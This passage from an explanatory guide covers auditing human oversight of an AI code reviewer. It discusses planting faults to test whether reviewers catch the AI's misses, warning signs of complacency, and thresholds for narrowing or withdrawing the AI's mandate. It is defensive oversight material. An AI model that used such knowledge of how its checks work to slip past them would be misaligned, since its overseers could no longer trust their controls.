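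Seeding also involves deceiving colleagues. Airport screeners know the tests happen but not which bags contain them, and a company can do the same by announcing the programme and explaining how it will use the results. It should not plant a fault under the name of an author who has not agreed to it, since the reviewer may think less of that author. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. A code reviewer would get so few tests that the scores would mostly reflect luck, and attaching rewards or penalties to them would give people a reason to warn each other about the tests.

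### Warning signs between audits

Everyday figures are still useful for deciding where to look, as long as nobody treats them as a verdict.

| Warning sign | Possible problem | What it could also mean | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides rise | People have stopped reading findings | The AI is wrong more often | Have experts judge a sample of findings and responses |
| Overrides fall | People agree without checking | The findings have improved | Plant wrong findings |
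| Overrides are similar for every type of finding | People dismiss everything alike | The types are equally reliable | Compare with each type's accuracy |
| Approvals rise and comments fall | Reviewers have become less attentive | The code has improved | Plant faults that the AI misses |
| Reviews get shorter | People are skimming | Changes are simpler or better explained | Compare similar changes and test detection |
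| Reviewers find nearly every planted fault | The tests are too easy or have leaked | Reviewers are very good | Have outsiders plant new, harder faults |
| Incidents rise | More faults are getting through | The company releases more or reports incidents better | Count incidents per change and trace their causes |

### When to change, narrow or withdraw the mandate

The company should set its thresholds before it sees any results, or the people who introduced the mandate will be tempted to explain bad ones away. The ICO likewise asks organisations to document acceptable error rates in advance, and suggests manual reviews when an automated process fails to meet them.

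The company could change how it reviews if detection of the AI's misses falls by 15 points or more and the interval excludes zero. It might show the AI's findings later, shorten the list or reduce the number of changes each person reviews. If the fall is that large but the interval includes zero, the company should plant more faults before deciding, because an uncertain result doesn't show that oversight still works.

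For code that moves money, the company should reverse the burden of proof and continue the mandate only if the audit rules out a fall of more than 15 points in the detection rate. The Swedish breast screening trial similarly set out to rule out a large increase in interval cancers. This standard is demanding, because even if the detection rate had not changed, the company would need about 150 planted faults in each round for an 80% chance of passing.

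Narrowing the mandate makes sense when the results differ by type of work. If the AI reviewer helps with ordinary changes but people miss more faults in payment code when they use it, the company can keep the mandate for ordinary changes and return to unaided human review for payment code.

The organization should withdraw the mandate if people working with the AI reviewer miss serious faults more often than people did alone, and changing the process has not fixed this. It should do the same if review takes longer without catching more faults. Engineers could still use the AI reviewer when they wanted to.

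Attempts to fix poor oversight need to be tested too. After poor results in covert tests in 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration gave about 98% of its screeners an extra day of training. Covert tests in 2017 again found deficiencies in screeners' performance, according to a later GAO report. The 2015 and 2017 tests may have differed, but attendance records alone could not have shown whether the training had worked.

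Some events should trigger a new audit before the next scheduled one. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that organisations must validate, and calls for triggers that require them to validate it again. For the payments company, these could include a new model, a sharp rise in workload or the departure of several senior reviewers. The company should compare each audit result with the original baseline as well as the previous result. If detection fell by five points a year and the company compared each year only with the last, the measured drop would never reach the 15-point threshold.

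A company can withdraw the AI only if people can take over its work. The ICO suggests having a fallback, such as manual review, and agreeing how long it will be used while developers fix the system. A company that cut its reviewing staff when it introduced the AI may be unable to sustain that fallback for more than a few days. It should work out how many changes its remaining reviewers could check properly without the AI, and be prepared to release no more than that.
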